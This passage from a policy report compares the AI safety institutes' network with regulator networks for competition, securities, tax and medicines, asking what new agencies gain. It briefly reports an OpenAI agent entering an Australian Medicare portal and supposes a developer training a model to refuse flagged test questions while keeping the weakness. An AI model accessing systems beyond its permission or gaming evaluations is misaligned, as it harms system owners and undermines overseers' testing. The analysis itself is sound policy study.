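Showing that a member benefited would require evidence that it later did something it could not have done before, such as repeating a test alone, correcting its methods, or warning a ministry about a danger it would otherwise have missed. Singapore's corrected maths score meets this standard, and the improvements between the second and third exercises arguably do too. Japan's team had suggested hiding the automatic marks from the human markers, who might be swayed by them, and in July the organisers kept the two apart. They also used two automatic markers instead of one. These changes are most useful to whoever runs the next test.

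There is good evidence that Kenya participated, but little that it benefited. The exercise reports do not show whether its institute has since tested a model on its own, or whether any Kenyan ministry acted on the results. Kiswahili speakers would be safer if the developers fixed the faults the markers found, but the institutes could only offer advice.

The more experienced members clearly gained something from Kenya. Without its staff, Singapore would have had to find other Kiswahili speakers or rely on automatic marks that were often wrong. This supports the idea that a new agency can trade local knowledge, but it does not show whether Kenya got a fair return.

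There appears to be no independent evaluation of the Network's effect on its members. The closest is a preprint by Adan and colleagues, which is based on public documents and examines roles rather than results. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which might at least reveal whether Kenya and Canada chose not to run models. It would be more direct to give each institute the same unfamiliar model before and after an exercise and see whether the institute's tests had improved.

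Such a comparison would require results that mean the same thing everywhere. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, notes that laboratories' safety-test protocols are rarely compatible. It describes a new initiative that aims, among other things, for a test done in Nairobi to carry the same weight in New York.

### Who sees the newest models

Judging by the reports, none of the joint exercises included an unreleased model. The models named in the reports were all free to download. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and Britain, get access to models before release through separate arrangements with developers. Even Britain's access is fragile, as its dealings with the US government in 2026 showed.

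Restricted releases are a further barrier. When a developer offers a new model only to selected customers, an institute outside that group cannot test it even as an ordinary user. The other members must then rely on what the developer publishes and what the American or British institute chooses to tell them. African researchers have the same difficulty. Adan and colleagues examined five African projects that measure what models can do, and none documented access before release. Their findings therefore come too late to affect the developer's decision to release the model.

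### What Britain and the United States could share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes a method for the two institutes to decide what to share with the Network. If information would be useful to others, the institutes should ask whether it contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful AI or threaten national security. They should share it if both answers are clearly no and withhold it from the Network if either is clearly yes, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one by one.

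Thurnherr proposes that the institutes share five things by default: lessons on how to build an institute, standards for evaluations, standards for managing risk, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident. They would take more care with detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts, and the results of tests on released models, deciding case by case whether to share them. By default, they would not give the Network unreleased models, the results of tests on those models, companies' technical secrets, or reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Once a developer releases a model, the institutes would decide case by case whether to share its earlier test results.

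The caution rests mainly on the risks of leaks and of losing companies' trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that a hostile partner could plant a hidden weakness in jointly built software, though it is about rivals such as the United States and China.

Thurnherr also raises some less obvious problems. If all institutes adopt the same methods, they may all miss the same danger, so some duplication is useful. An institute may also find it harder to abandon a research plan once others have built on it.

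The proposal protects the senders well, but it guarantees newcomers little that they could not get elsewhere. Britain's testing software, for example, is already public. Detailed test methods would do much more to help a new institute run its own tests, but the institute would get them only through case-by-case decisions.

Thurnherr's case for building capacity also rests largely on the benefits to the British and American institutes. Their resources are limited, and better-informed partners could help them reach their research goals sooner. This gives them a reason to invest in institutes that might soon contribute research, but much less reason to help a government that is starting from nothing. Thurnherr expects this provisional scheme to change, for instance if institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information.

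### An agent in a Medicare portal

In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the Australian government on 10 September.

Australia was about as well prepared as a member of the Network could be. It had belonged from the start, had run models in both 2025 exercises, and had tested agents' hacking skills in one of them. But skill in testing models does not make someone else share a warning sooner. Australian officials needed only to know which portal the agent had entered, when, and what it had done there, to check their records and secure the system.

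If the American or British institute also knew about the incident in August, a firm practice of telling the affected country at once could have saved time. If neither knew, the Network had nothing to pass on, and only a faster report from OpenAI would have helped. Australia's technical capacity was not the obstacle in either case.

Thurnherr's scheme does not fit this case well. It would keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies out of the Network, because thieves could use them to steal a model. But here the agent entered a system belonging to a member government, which needed to know what had happened. Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports, and the affected government could receive one that described what happened on its own system but left out any weaknesses in the company's.

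The members would also have to agree on what to report. Thurnherr lists the meaning of "cause" as an open question in defining an AI incident, and governments might well disagree about an agent that enters a system without doing visible damage. In 2024, Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network could eventually have a clearing house for information, with secure channels like those that financial intelligence units use to exchange data. This could get a warning to the right country quickly, provided the company or an institute reported the incident.

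## Do networks of regulators help new agencies as much as experienced ones?

Competition and securities regulators have exchanged information voluntarily for decades, and new agencies seem to benefit. They get training, model rules and contacts, and securities regulators that belong to their international body are more likely to start enforcing new laws. Experienced agencies have the advantage in live cases, where help depends on legal powers, past dealings and the consent of companies. The studies provide better evidence of what each group gains than of how much it gains.

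### How competition agencies share a case

Competition agencies act against price-fixing and decide whether companies may merge. Nearly all of them belong to the International Competition Network (ICN), an informal body that began in October 2001 and works by consensus. ICN (2022) counted 142 member agencies from 130 jurisdictions. The network's working groups hold seminars, maintain a library of online training and write recommended practices, which members can choose whether to adopt.

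Agencies looking at the same companies deal with each other directly, because the network itself does not investigate. Suppose two makers of hospital scanners want to merge, and both sell in Canada and Kenya. Each agency can ask the companies which other governments they have notified. The case officers then telephone each other, compare timetables and discuss whether the merger would raise prices. They can usually do this without a formal agreement, as long as they don't share the companies' confidential documents. To share those, they normally need the companies' permission, called a waiver. With a waiver, they can compare evidence and look for a remedy that works in both countries, such as the sale of a factory.

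Agencies that cooperate still make their own decisions. In 2016 the American agency challenged a merger of two Canadian chemical companies, while the Canadian agency, which had worked closely with it, let the deal through. Taladay and Ryu-Naya (2022) explain in *International Competition Cooperation* that Canadian law at the time allowed a merger if the gains in efficiency outweighed the harm to competition.

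Merging companies often sign waivers because they want approval quickly. Members of a price-fixing cartel have less reason to, since evidence they give one agency could lead to fines from another. OECD/ICN (2021), a joint report by the network and the OECD (a group of mainly rich countries), found that 67 percent of the agencies that responded to its survey had obtained waivers and shared company documents in merger cases, compared with 51 percent in cartel cases and 33 percent in cases of abuse by a single company.

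The OECD counted 206 cooperation agreements between pairs of countries or agencies in 2021, up from 87 a decade earlier. Most are what competition lawyers call first-generation agreements, which cover only information that is not confidential or that a company has agreed to release. Agencies could usually share this without an agreement. Second-generation agreements, which let agencies exchange confidential information without asking the company, remain rare. Seven agencies in the joint survey confirmed that they could do this outside a regional network, one more than in 2012.

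### What 62 agencies said about the benefits

According to OECD/ICN, agencies gain significantly from cooperating on cases "regardless of their respective size and level of maturity". If that is right, a new AI institute need not worry much about joining a network of stronger partners. But the claim is based on self-reports from agencies that were not typical of the membership.

The organisers ran the survey in 2019 and received 62 replies. Of these, 54 came from competition agencies that were members of the OECD or regular participants in its competition committee, and every such agency replied. Only eight came from agencies that belonged to the ICN alone, including those of Kenya, Seychelles, Ecuador and Uzbekistan. European agencies sent 58 percent of the replies and African agencies 6 percent.

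More than half of the ICN's members did not reply to the survey. The report puts the share at 53 percent in one place and 61 percent in another. Even using the lower figure, only about one in ten members without an OECD link took part. Asian and African agencies made up over half of those that did not reply. The report does not establish why, but suggests that some may have lacked the staff to fill in the questionnaire or felt they had too little experience to report. If so, the survey missed many of the agencies whose answers would show whether newcomers benefit.

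All the agencies that answered the question on benefits said that cooperation was beneficial, but their answers don't show how much each agency gained. Many also admitted that they kept no systematic record of their cooperation and were estimating. The officials who answered may well have been the ones who do this work, and people are usually reluctant to say that their own work has no benefit.

The written answers are more informative. One small agency from outside the EU said it had fewer resources than others and so gained from joint training and help in understanding new markets. Younger agencies that cooperated less on cases tended to name general benefits, such as learning skills and building technical capacity. Older agencies more often described established arrangements with regular partners. The evidence therefore supports the claim that agencies of every age find something to value,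 which is weaker than the report's headline claim.

Younger agencies named capacity-building as their main benefit, but the questionnaire defined cooperation as work on specific cases and expressly excluded capacity-building. ICN (2018) shows that the organisers had made the same exclusion in an earlier survey in 2012. Younger agencies' gains from training could be larger than the figures suggest, but nobody collected the data to show it.

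Frédéric Jenny, then vice-president of the French competition authority, was already sceptical of such testimony in *International Cooperation on Competition* (2003), which tries to explain why enforcers credited cooperation with making national practices more alike when there was no clear evidence that it had. As chair of the OECD's competition committee, Jenny co-signed the foreword to the 2021 report. That report gives many good examples of cooperation but still does not compare what agencies achieved with and without it.

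### Who gets help with cases

More agencies have gained experience of cooperating on cases, but the share that have worked with many foreign agencies has hardly grown. In a survey covering 2007 to 2012, 31 percent of responding agencies had no experience of case cooperation outside their regional networks. In the next survey, which covered the years to 2018, 9 percent had none. The share that had worked with one to five foreign agencies rose from 35 to 50 percent, while the share that had worked with more than five rose only from 35 to 37 percent.

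This change may be partly due to which agencies replied. The OECD's *International Enforcement Co-operation* reports 57 replies from the 120 agencies approached in 2012. Barbados, Honduras, Malaysia and Zambia replied then but not in 2019, when some other small agencies replied for the first time. The number of replies from agencies with no OECD link fell from eleven to eight. The figures count partners but don't measure how much each one helped.

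Agencies most often rated legal limits as a highly important obstacle, followed by the absence of a waiver, and skill does not remove either. In August 2016 the Norwegian agency asked its Danish counterpart for help with an investigation. Both agencies were experienced and their countries had close ties, but Norway is outside the EU, and the agreement between the agencies did not cover inspections. The Danes could not help with fact-finding, so the Norwegians had to ask the company in Denmark to provide information voluntarily. A revised agreement in 2017 solved the problem.

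New agencies face these legal limits and other obstacles too. About half of the agencies that answered a question about working with an unfamiliar partner said it would be different. They would not know whom to call or how the other country protected secrets, and would find it harder to speak frankly. Some said that a willing partner could overcome this. But established relationships take less effort to use than new ones, and OECD/ICN notes that this gives agencies a reason to stay with the partners they have. A newcomer could therefore lose out even if no one meant to exclude it.

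Deeper cooperation tends to begin among close allies. In 2020, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand set up a framework for helping one another with investigations. It includes a model for second-generation agreements between pairs of members. The same five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so their governments trusted one another long before the framework existed. A new agency in another country could be left out of such a framework even if it were competent.

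Reciprocity seems to matter more as an informal expectation than as a formal requirement. Fewer than half of the survey's respondents said whether they made it a condition of sharing confidential information, and only 15 percent of those did. Several agencies said they might help less if they expected nothing in return.

The burden of cooperation falls hardest on small agencies, as one would expect if much of the work does not shrink with an agency's size. ICN members said that a lack of resources was the main constraint on taking part in the network. One agency in the joint survey said that its international unit of five people had to translate or interpret everything, which left less time for the cooperation itself. Smaller agencies also found it hard to budget for cooperation when they could not predict how often they would need it.

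The ICN has tried to make participation easier. It has held special sessions for young and developing agencies at its annual conference since 2017, and in 2022 it recommended online access to events, more openings for speakers and a programme to help members reform their laws. When it asked members what the network should achieve in ten years, the most common theme was wider participation, often for new, younger and less active agencies. This suggests that those agencies were not yet participating fully.

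Regional networks offer more to small agencies, because law can partly make up for a lack of trust. In 2013 Italian officials made surprise inspections in Italy on behalf of Lithuania's competition agency, which suspected a price agreement involving Italian companies. EU law provides for such help, so Lithuania did not need to be a major force in world competition policy to receive it. Many agencies outside the EU also described regional cooperation as the most common and effective kind they had, though the quality of regional arrangements varies widely.

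This fits the idea that a duty to share narrows the gap between strong and weak agencies, but EU agencies also have similar laws, regular meetings and a common authority above them, which could have the same effect. Some small EU agencies cooperate little with anyone outside the EU, perhaps because the regional network already meets their needs.

### Insider trading: having a rule and enforcing it

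The evidence on securities regulators is better, because researchers have studied what they did after joining a network. Their main forum, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), is voluntary, is not based on a treaty, and covers more than 95 percent of the world's stock markets. It sets standards and trains regulators from emerging markets.

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, examined rules against insider trading (dealing in shares using information the public does not have) in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. They looked separately at whether a country adopted such rules and whether it then enforced them. They also distinguished direct ties to powerful regulators from membership of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO).

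Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful regulators abroad were more likely to adopt the rules, and IOSCO members were more likely to enforce them afterwards. A country may therefore have adopted the rules under the influence of a powerful regulator, then gained the ability or will to enforce them from IOSCO's wider membership.

The enforcement result is better evidence of capacity. A parliament can ban insider trading quickly, but to enforce the ban, a regulator has to notice a suspicious trade, find out who was behind it and prove what that person knew. The link between network membership and enforcement suggests, as a satisfaction survey could not, that a voluntary network can help a regulator do something it has not done before.

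However, a common cause may explain the link, since a government that is serious about its stock market might both join IOSCO and prosecute insiders. The study covers enforcement that came after adoption, which weakens the argument that enforcement led countries to join but does not rule out a common cause. Starting to enforce a law also does not show that a regulator enforces it well.

The study is also about newcomers to a particular task, and does not compare their gains with those of experienced regulators. Experienced regulators probably gained too, since an American investigator who follows a suspicious trade abroad is better off if the other country also treats it as an offence.

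Some regulators have a better chance than others of joining networks. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Transnational networks and domestic agencies*, cites a 2014 study by Bach and Newman for the point that independence from government makes it easier for regulators to form relationships with foreign counterparts. Needing a minister's approval for every letter abroad will slow an agency down, however good its staff are. Independence may help a regulator both build ties and prosecute well-connected insiders, so it could be a common cause of the two.

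### How a standard spread among securities regulators

In 2002 IOSCO introduced a memorandum under which regulators promise one another the fullest help their laws permit in enforcing securities law. It sets out how to request information, how the recipient may use it, and when a regulator may refuse a request. A signatory must have the legal power to obtain and share the information, so some countries had to change their secrecy laws before their regulators could sign.

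A chapter by Van der Heijden and Schalk follows 104 regulators from 2002 to 2015 to find out why some signed sooner than others. They treat bilateral cooperation agreements as a sign of regular contact and test two explanations. Regulators might copy or learn from their direct partners, so they should sign sooner as more of those partners sign. Or powerful regulators might push the standard on others, so having well-connected partners should matter most.

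A regulator's contacts can lead it to sign the memorandum, but signing can also change whom it makes agreements with. To separate these effects, the researchers used a model in which ties and signing develop together. It starts from the real network, simulates regulators signing the memorandum or forming new ties one step at a time, and estimates which influences best reproduce the real changes.

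If the share of a regulator's partners that have signed rises by *d*, the rate at which the regulator itself signs is multiplied by *e* to the power of *β × d*, where *β* is the strength of the partners' influence. The last column of the table gives this multiplier for a rise of 30 percentage points.

| Period | Signatories in the sample, start to end | *β* | Effect of a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
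| 2002–2007 | 7 to 43 | 2.12 | Rate multiplied by about 1.9 |
| 2007–2011 | 43 to 76 | 3.33 | Rate multiplied by about 2.7 |
| 2011–2015 | 76 to 101 | −1.40 | Not distinguishable from no effect |

Having well-connected partners made no clear difference. Bach and Newman found that ties to powerful regulators do matter, but the two studies use different definitions of power. In Van der Heijden's model, a powerful regulator is one with many agreements, and it may not have a large market. Joining an information exchange may also take less pressure than passing a criminal law.

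The model controls for the number of years since the law made a regulator independent, which is a rough proxy for experience. In the first period, regulators with ten more years of independence signed about 10 percent faster, but this difference was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the results for later periods were no clearer. Being new does not by itself seem to have held regulators back. But the study does not measure staff or skills, and a regulator can be independent for thirty years and still have few specialists.

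The sample also favours successful regulators, because it includes only those that had signed by the time the researchers collected their data in 2016. Regulators too weak to meet the conditions are missing, so the sample can explain who signed late but not who never managed to. The researchers also left out the regulators of Central and West Africa, which signed through regional bodies, because little can be learned from a joint signature about each national regulator.

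According to IOSCO's reports, most regulators in emerging markets favoured the memorandum in 2007 but had trouble preparing applications and meeting the requirements. Some saw little need for it because they had few cross-border cases. A year later, regulators were still struggling to get the necessary powers from their legislatures. Foreign regulators can explain what a good secrecy law looks like, but the national legislature has to pass it.

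Besides peer influence, agencies faced pressure from IOSCO itself, which told members to sign by 2010. In 2013 it created a watch-list of those that had not, and in 2014 it gradually took away their leadership posts, committee seats and votes. This pressure may explain why partners' behaviour no longer mattered in the last period. By then, a new agency could have signed because it had learned something, because it feared for its reputation, or because it wanted to keep its vote. Signature data cannot distinguish between these reasons, and only the first implies that the agency had become more capable.

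The memorandum probably helped regulators with few contacts the most. Regulators built up bilateral agreements slowly, and by 2015 the average one in the sample had about 13. They tended to make agreements with their partners' partners, which favours regulators that are already well connected. Signing the memorandum immediately connected a regulator to every other signatory, around a hundred, without negotiating with each. During the first period, pairs that had both signed became less likely to make a separate agreement, as one would expect if the memorandum served the same purpose.

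Signatories have made considerable use of the memorandum, and the number of requests for information has grown, but the chapter gives only totals. If most requests come from a few rich countries and go to small ones, the memorandum may mainly have given experienced regulators more regulators to ask for help, while new ones answer their requests. Counts of the requests each regulator sent and received would largely show who benefits.

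### What this means for AI safety institutes

It would be more useful to record what each institute does after joining the International Network, as Bach and Newman did for securities regulators, than to survey the Network's ten members. A survey would probably produce the same unanimous approval as the ICN's and reveal as little. An institute could easily adopt the Network's guide to good practice without running a sound test of its own, just as a country can pass a law against insider trading without enforcing it. A researcher would also have to account for the governments keenest on AI testing being the most likely both to join the Network and to hire testers. Ten members are too few for the statistical methods used on securities regulators.

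The help that new competition agencies value most should carry over well to AI safety. Training, model documents and a list of contacts are useful to anyone setting up a technical office, whatever it regulates. They are also easy to share and contain little confidential information. But AI methods go out of date faster than merger law, so the ICN's advice to its working groups to review all their old material would matter more in AI safety.

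Case cooperation carries over less well, because it depends on consent that AI developers have little reason to give. A company that wants to merge needs approval, and may get it sooner if it waives confidentiality so that agencies can share its information. Most AI safety institutes cannot block the release of a model, so a developer gains little by letting one institute send confidential results to another. Cartel cases may be a closer comparison, since a developer might fear that being open with one government will cause it trouble with the others. Governments could give developers more reason to consent by making market access depend on test results, but a small country that tried this alone might not get the model.

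A standard agreement on exchanging test results and warnings, modeled on the securities memorandum, could also help new institutes. It would save each of them from negotiating with every other, and would make access depend less on long-standing relationships. Small states might join through a regional body, as the Central and West African securities regulators did. But IOSCO's signatories had to be able to obtain information from the companies they regulate, and most AI institutes have no such power. For now, the agreement could cover only what the institutes already hold, with exceptions for anything a developer had given them in confidence.

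## What do poorer states gain from tax data and medicine assessments made elsewhere?

Poorer states have used foreign bank data to find extra tax revenue, and have approved medicines based on assessments they could not easily have made alone. But the gains are uneven. In one year, seven African countries reported almost half of all the revenue attributed to tax exchange across the continent since 2009, and national decisions on medicines often come months after a joint assessment. In both fields, a state that receives good information still needs officials with the time and legal power to act on it.

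### How tax authorities exchange data

Suppose a Ugandan business owner keeps money in a London bank. Uganda taxes its residents on interest they earn abroad, but its tax authority cannot order a British bank to disclose the account. It needs help from the British tax authority.

Under exchange on request, a Ugandan auditor who suspects the owner of hiding income writes to the British authority through a designated office. The request must identify the taxpayer, or a defined group of taxpayers, and explain why the records matter. The auditor can't ask for every Ugandan's account in the hope of finding something. The British authority then uses its own powers to get the records from the bank and sends them to Uganda. This works only if the auditor already has a well-founded suspicion, which a new agency may struggle to form.

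Automatic exchange gives countries tax data without their first having to suspect a particular taxpayer. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks check which of their customers are tax residents of other countries and report those accounts once a year to the local tax authority, which sends each country the data on its own residents.

A country that wants to receive the data must have laws that keep it confidential, penalties for officials who leak it, and secure computers. Assessors check these safeguards before other countries start sending data. The tax authority also needs software to read the files and match foreign account holders to its own taxpayers. The country normally has to send data too, so its banks must report on their foreign customers. If its banks are ready to report but its data security isn't good enough, it may have to send data before it can receive any. Trust matters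 here much as it does in the exchange of AI test results, but a tax authority can earn it by passing a published set of checks.

The Global Forum, which has more than 170 member countries and territories, oversees both kinds of exchange. It reports that 54 developing countries have committed to automatic exchange and 41 have begun (OECD, *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*, 2026). Many of these countries are middle-income, and the figures do not show how many of the 41 receive data as well as send it. In Africa, eight countries were exchanging automatically by the end of 2025: Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Seychelles, South Africa and Uganda. Only Rwanda and Uganda were low-income by the World Bank's classification, and both started that year.

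As a group, developing countries receive much more tax data than they send. In 2024 they received information on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion and sent information on 21 million worth €440 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). One would expect this if their rich residents keep more money abroad than foreigners keep with them. It also means that reciprocity can favour poorer states when the rules oblige everyone to send what they have, although it works against new agencies in voluntary networks.

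### The revenue that African states report

African countries have identified €4.6 billion in additional revenue since 2009 through exchanging tax information and related measures, including €417 million in 2025, according to the OECD's *Continued progress on transparency and exchange of information for tax purposes boost* (2026). The total covers tax, interest and penalties, and includes money from voluntary disclosure programmes, in which people admit to hidden income, usually in return for lighter penalties. Some of these people probably came forward because they feared that the exchange of information would expose them, but others may have done so only because the terms were favourable.

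A tax authority can identify revenue that it never collects, because a correct bill may go unpaid. The OECD's *African countries reap highest-ever fiscal benefits from tax transparency* (2024) uses "identified" and "collected" for the same kind of revenue, so it is unclear how much reached the treasuries.

The gains are also concentrated. Seven African countries reported €2.2 billion in 2023, more than all of Africa had reported in the previous thirteen years, but the 2025 figure was less than a fifth of that. One or two large cases or a generous disclosure programme could produce such a jump. Latin American countries have identified more than €29 billion since 2009 (Regfollower, 2026), about six times Africa's total. Latin America is richer, so this gap does not show that its tax officials are better at using the data.

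A record 25 African countries requested tax information from other countries in 2025, whereas a few countries used to make most of the continent's requests. The number of requests almost doubled from 888 in 2023 to 1,756 in 2024, according to the Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *EOI in Africa*. The alliance, a campaign group, still considers the system "only partially functioning" for Africa. But the increase does show that auditors have learned to use the system, which is better evidence of capacity than the number of officials trained.

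African countries had more than 3,500 relationships for exchanging tax data in force at the end of 2025, and 85 percent of them rested on one multilateral convention. Like the securities regulators' memorandum, the convention makes it easier to find partners because a small authority does not have to negotiate with each one separately.

None of these figures shows what the authorities would have found without exchange. The tax authorities report their own results, and the Global Forum, which publishes them, exists to promote exchange. Even so, a sum that officials trace to particular information is much better evidence than a survey in which every member says cooperation is useful.

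### Ecuador's emails to firms

The best evidence on what a tax authority can do with information about hidden income comes from Ecuador, and it is discouraging. The information was domestic, reported to the tax authority by firms' customers, card companies, banks and the customs service. The authority could add up the transactions reported for each firm and compare the total with what the firm had declared. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines what happened when the authority first used these reports on a large scale.

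In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority emailed almost 8,000 firms that appeared to have declared too little revenue, and asked them to correct their returns. Between 11 and 19 percent did so in each of the three rounds. Some emails never arrived, but most firms seem to have ignored the request. They risked little by doing so, because the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if an official had delivered a written notice in person. It had used email because it could not afford to deliver notices that way.

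In the first round, the email did not mention the size of the gap, and firms that raised their declared revenue did so by an average of 36 cents per dollar of the gap. In the next two rounds, the email gave the authority's own figure, and firms raised their declared revenue by 93 cents per dollar. More than a third of those that corrected their returns matched the figure exactly, admitting only what the authority already knew.

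The firms also declared 96 cents more in costs for every extra dollar of revenue. Because the tax is on profit, this wiped out most of the gain. At these average rates, a firm that learned of a $100,000 gap would declare $93,000 more revenue and about $89,000 more costs, leaving less than $4,000 of extra profit. Ecuadorian firms had to pay 15 percent of their profit to employees and then 25 percent tax on the rest, so the treasury would get about $790.

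The most common heading for the new costs was "Other Administrative Costs", and some of them may have been genuine. Carrillo and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the risk of punishment falls as the ratio of declared profit to declared revenue rises. A large business that reports a tiny profit looks suspicious, so a dishonest firm has a reason to hide costs as well as revenue and pass for a small business with a normal margin. If the tax authority then proves the hidden revenue, the firm can bring back the hidden costs or invent new ones. The authority needs a full audit to tell which the firm has done, and the data were supposed to reduce the need for such audits.

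Ecuador later did much better with more specific information. In 2016 it wrote to over 1,500 firms, telling them to remove deductions from their returns for purchases from "ghost firms", fake companies that exist to issue false receipts. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023), in *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, found that reported income tax rose by $20.6 million within three months, although many firms again failed to respond. Those that responded owed an average of more than $44,000 extra.

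The notices cost almost nothing to send, but they depended on a lot of earlier work. Officials had searched audits, tips and tax records for suspicious suppliers, tried to contact them, published a list of suspects and removed the firms that proved they were real. This left 811 ghost firms. A foreign partner could supply some of the raw data for such a list, but it could hardly make the visits to registered addresses.

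Because both studies used domestic data, neither shows how useful foreign bank data are. Taxpayers could find it harder to offset income reported from abroad, since they can invent fewer expenses against interest on a private account than against a shop's sales. But the data could also be harder for the tax authority to use, because a bank balance is not itself income and the name on a foreign record may match dozens of taxpayers. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reports alone are unlikely to improve a poor country's ability to tax, but could become useful as they cover more transactions and enforcement improves. This probably applies to foreign data too.

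An AI developer could react to a bad test result much as the Ecuadorian firms reacted to the emails. If an institute tells the developer which questions its model answered dangerously, the developer could train the model to refuse those questions and leave the underlying weakness in place. The institute would need new questions and access to the retrained model to check whether the weakness remained. An agency that had only received the original result from abroad would have neither.

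### Experts who help with the audit

Tax Inspectors Without Borders, a programme run by the OECD and the UN Development Programme, addresses the shortage of enforcement skills by sending experienced auditors to work with local officials on live cases. A visiting auditor might help question the price at which a mining company sells ore to its own subsidiary abroad, since underpricing such sales is a common way to move profit out of a country. The local officials remain in charge of the case and see how an expert decides which documents to ask for.

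The African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), an association of the continent's tax authorities, also supports audits. In 2025 this work led to tax bills of $907.8 million, of which the authorities collected $685.8 million, according to ATAF (2026). The amount collected is about €590 million, more than the €417 million that African countries merely identified through exchange that year.

The two totals do not prove that experts are worth more than data. ATAF reports on its own programme, the supported audits may have promised a lot of money from the start, and local staff might have won part of it without help. Some of the audits may also have used exchanged data, which would make the totals overlap. But audit support at least produces a tax bill that the authority can try to collect, while bank account data may go unread.

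Audit support is hard to expand because an expert can work on only a few cases at a time. Courses reach far more people. OECD programmes trained more than 22,000 tax officials in 2025 (OECD, 2026), although attendance is weak evidence of what they could do afterwards. In AI safety, the equivalent of audit support would be for a British or Singaporean tester to spend a few months with a new institute while it tests a model that one of its country's ministries plans to use.

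### How medicines regulators rely on one another

A regulator that assesses a medicine from scratch needs chemists, pharmacologists and statisticians to read thousands of pages. If another regulator has already assessed the medicine, the first can draw on that work instead, a practice called reliance.

Suppose a company wants to sell in Zambia a heart drug that a European regulator has already approved. The company applies in Zambia and agrees to let officials there see the full European assessment. The officials check that the drug has the same ingredients and is made in the same factory by the same process. They then look at anything that might be different in Zambia. For example, the tablets may have to survive months in a hot storeroom, or patients may be taking other medicines that European patients rarely use. The Zambian regulator then approves or refuses the drug and is responsible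 for that decision.

How much work a regulator must do to assess a medicine depends on the product. Zambia's regulator uses verification, abridged review or full review, according to *Assessment of compliance with good review practices by medicine assessors*. In general, verification confirms that a product matches one that a trusted regulator has approved, abridged review also examines the parts that matter locally, and full review covers everything. A regulator with few specialists can save them for products that nobody else has assessed.

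The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators on a four-level scale. At level 1 a country has some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2 the system performs some of the essential functions. At level 3 the system is stable and works well, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving. Other countries can use the grades to judge whose assessments they can probably trust, and a weak regulator can use them to see what it has to fix.

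The WHO also assesses some medicines itself, mainly for diseases that are common in poor countries. Under its collaborative registration procedure, it shares its reports with national regulators, which can then register the medicine in about 90 days. A similar procedure covers products that regulators such as the European Medicines Agency have approved. Under both procedures, a poor country receives a finished, high-quality assessment, which its regulator needs the skill to understand but not to reproduce.

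### ZaZiBoNa

Regulators in southern Africa share the work of assessing medicines. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began the scheme in 2013 and named it ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of each country's name. All four had long backlogs and high staff turnover, and lacked the expertise to assess some kinds of medicine. The scheme has since spread across the 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community (SADC).

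*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa, the Southern African Development Community Collaborative Medicines* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme works. A company sends the same application, with a fee, to every country where it wants to sell the product, and at least two of these must be active members of the scheme. A coordinator picks one country to review the application and another to check the review, and the WHO checks the quality of both reports. Assessors from all the active members discuss the case at a quarterly meeting and agree on a single list of questions for the company. They recommend for or against the product, usually after two rounds of this. ZaZiBoNa has no legal power, so each country then makes its own decision.

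An active member of ZaZiBoNa needs a medicines registration law, suitable guidelines, and its own staff to assess applications and inspect factories. Non-active members can attend but do not assess applications. They may still benefit, because a country can use a ZaZiBoNa report to approve a product it did not review.

Active members differ a lot in size. The table shows how many assessors each had in 2021 and how many of them worked on ZaZiBoNa (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*).

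| Country | All staff | Assessors | Assessors who worked on ZaZiBoNa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 93 | 9 | 9 |
| DR Congo | 300 | 75 | 4 |
| Malawi | 53 | 8 | 4 |
| Mozambique | 87 | 9 | 5 |
| Namibia | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| South Africa | 237 | 33 | 12 |
| Tanzania | 290 | 59 | 20 |
| Zambia | 120 | 18 | 14 |
| Zimbabwe | 135 | 20 | 20 |

Namibia put six of its eight assessors on joint work, while South Africa put about a third of its assessors on it and the Democratic Republic of Congo one in nineteen. This fits the idea that cooperation takes a bigger share of a small agency's staff, although the assessors also had other duties and the table does not show how much time they spent on joint work. Tanzania, Zimbabwe and Zambia together supplied more than half of the assessors. Five of the nine regulators complained that members shared the work unequally.

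The scheme is cheap, with each joint recommendation costing an average of $2,768 in the first five years, according to a study by Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman whose abstract appears in Medical Brief's *SADC harmonised medicines regulatory initiative a lesson for Africa*. SADC (2024) reports that the scheme had assessed more than 350 products and trained over 150 staff by its tenth anniversary. Most of the products are generics, so other regulators have already examined the original medicines.

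However, it remains a small part of its members' work. In Zimbabwe, a founder and one of the largest contributors, it accounted for 11 percent of new registrations in both 2017 and 2019 and 4 percent in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*.

### Faster advice, slower decisions

The members aimed for a median of nine months from the start of a joint assessment to the recommendation, including the time companies take to answer questions. The median was five months in 2014 and nine in each of the next three years, then rose to 18 in 2018 and returned to nine in 2019. Across all 333 applications assessed by the end of 2021, the median was 12 months. Some members took more than 650 days to approve medicines through their national procedures in 2020, so the joint route looks much quicker.

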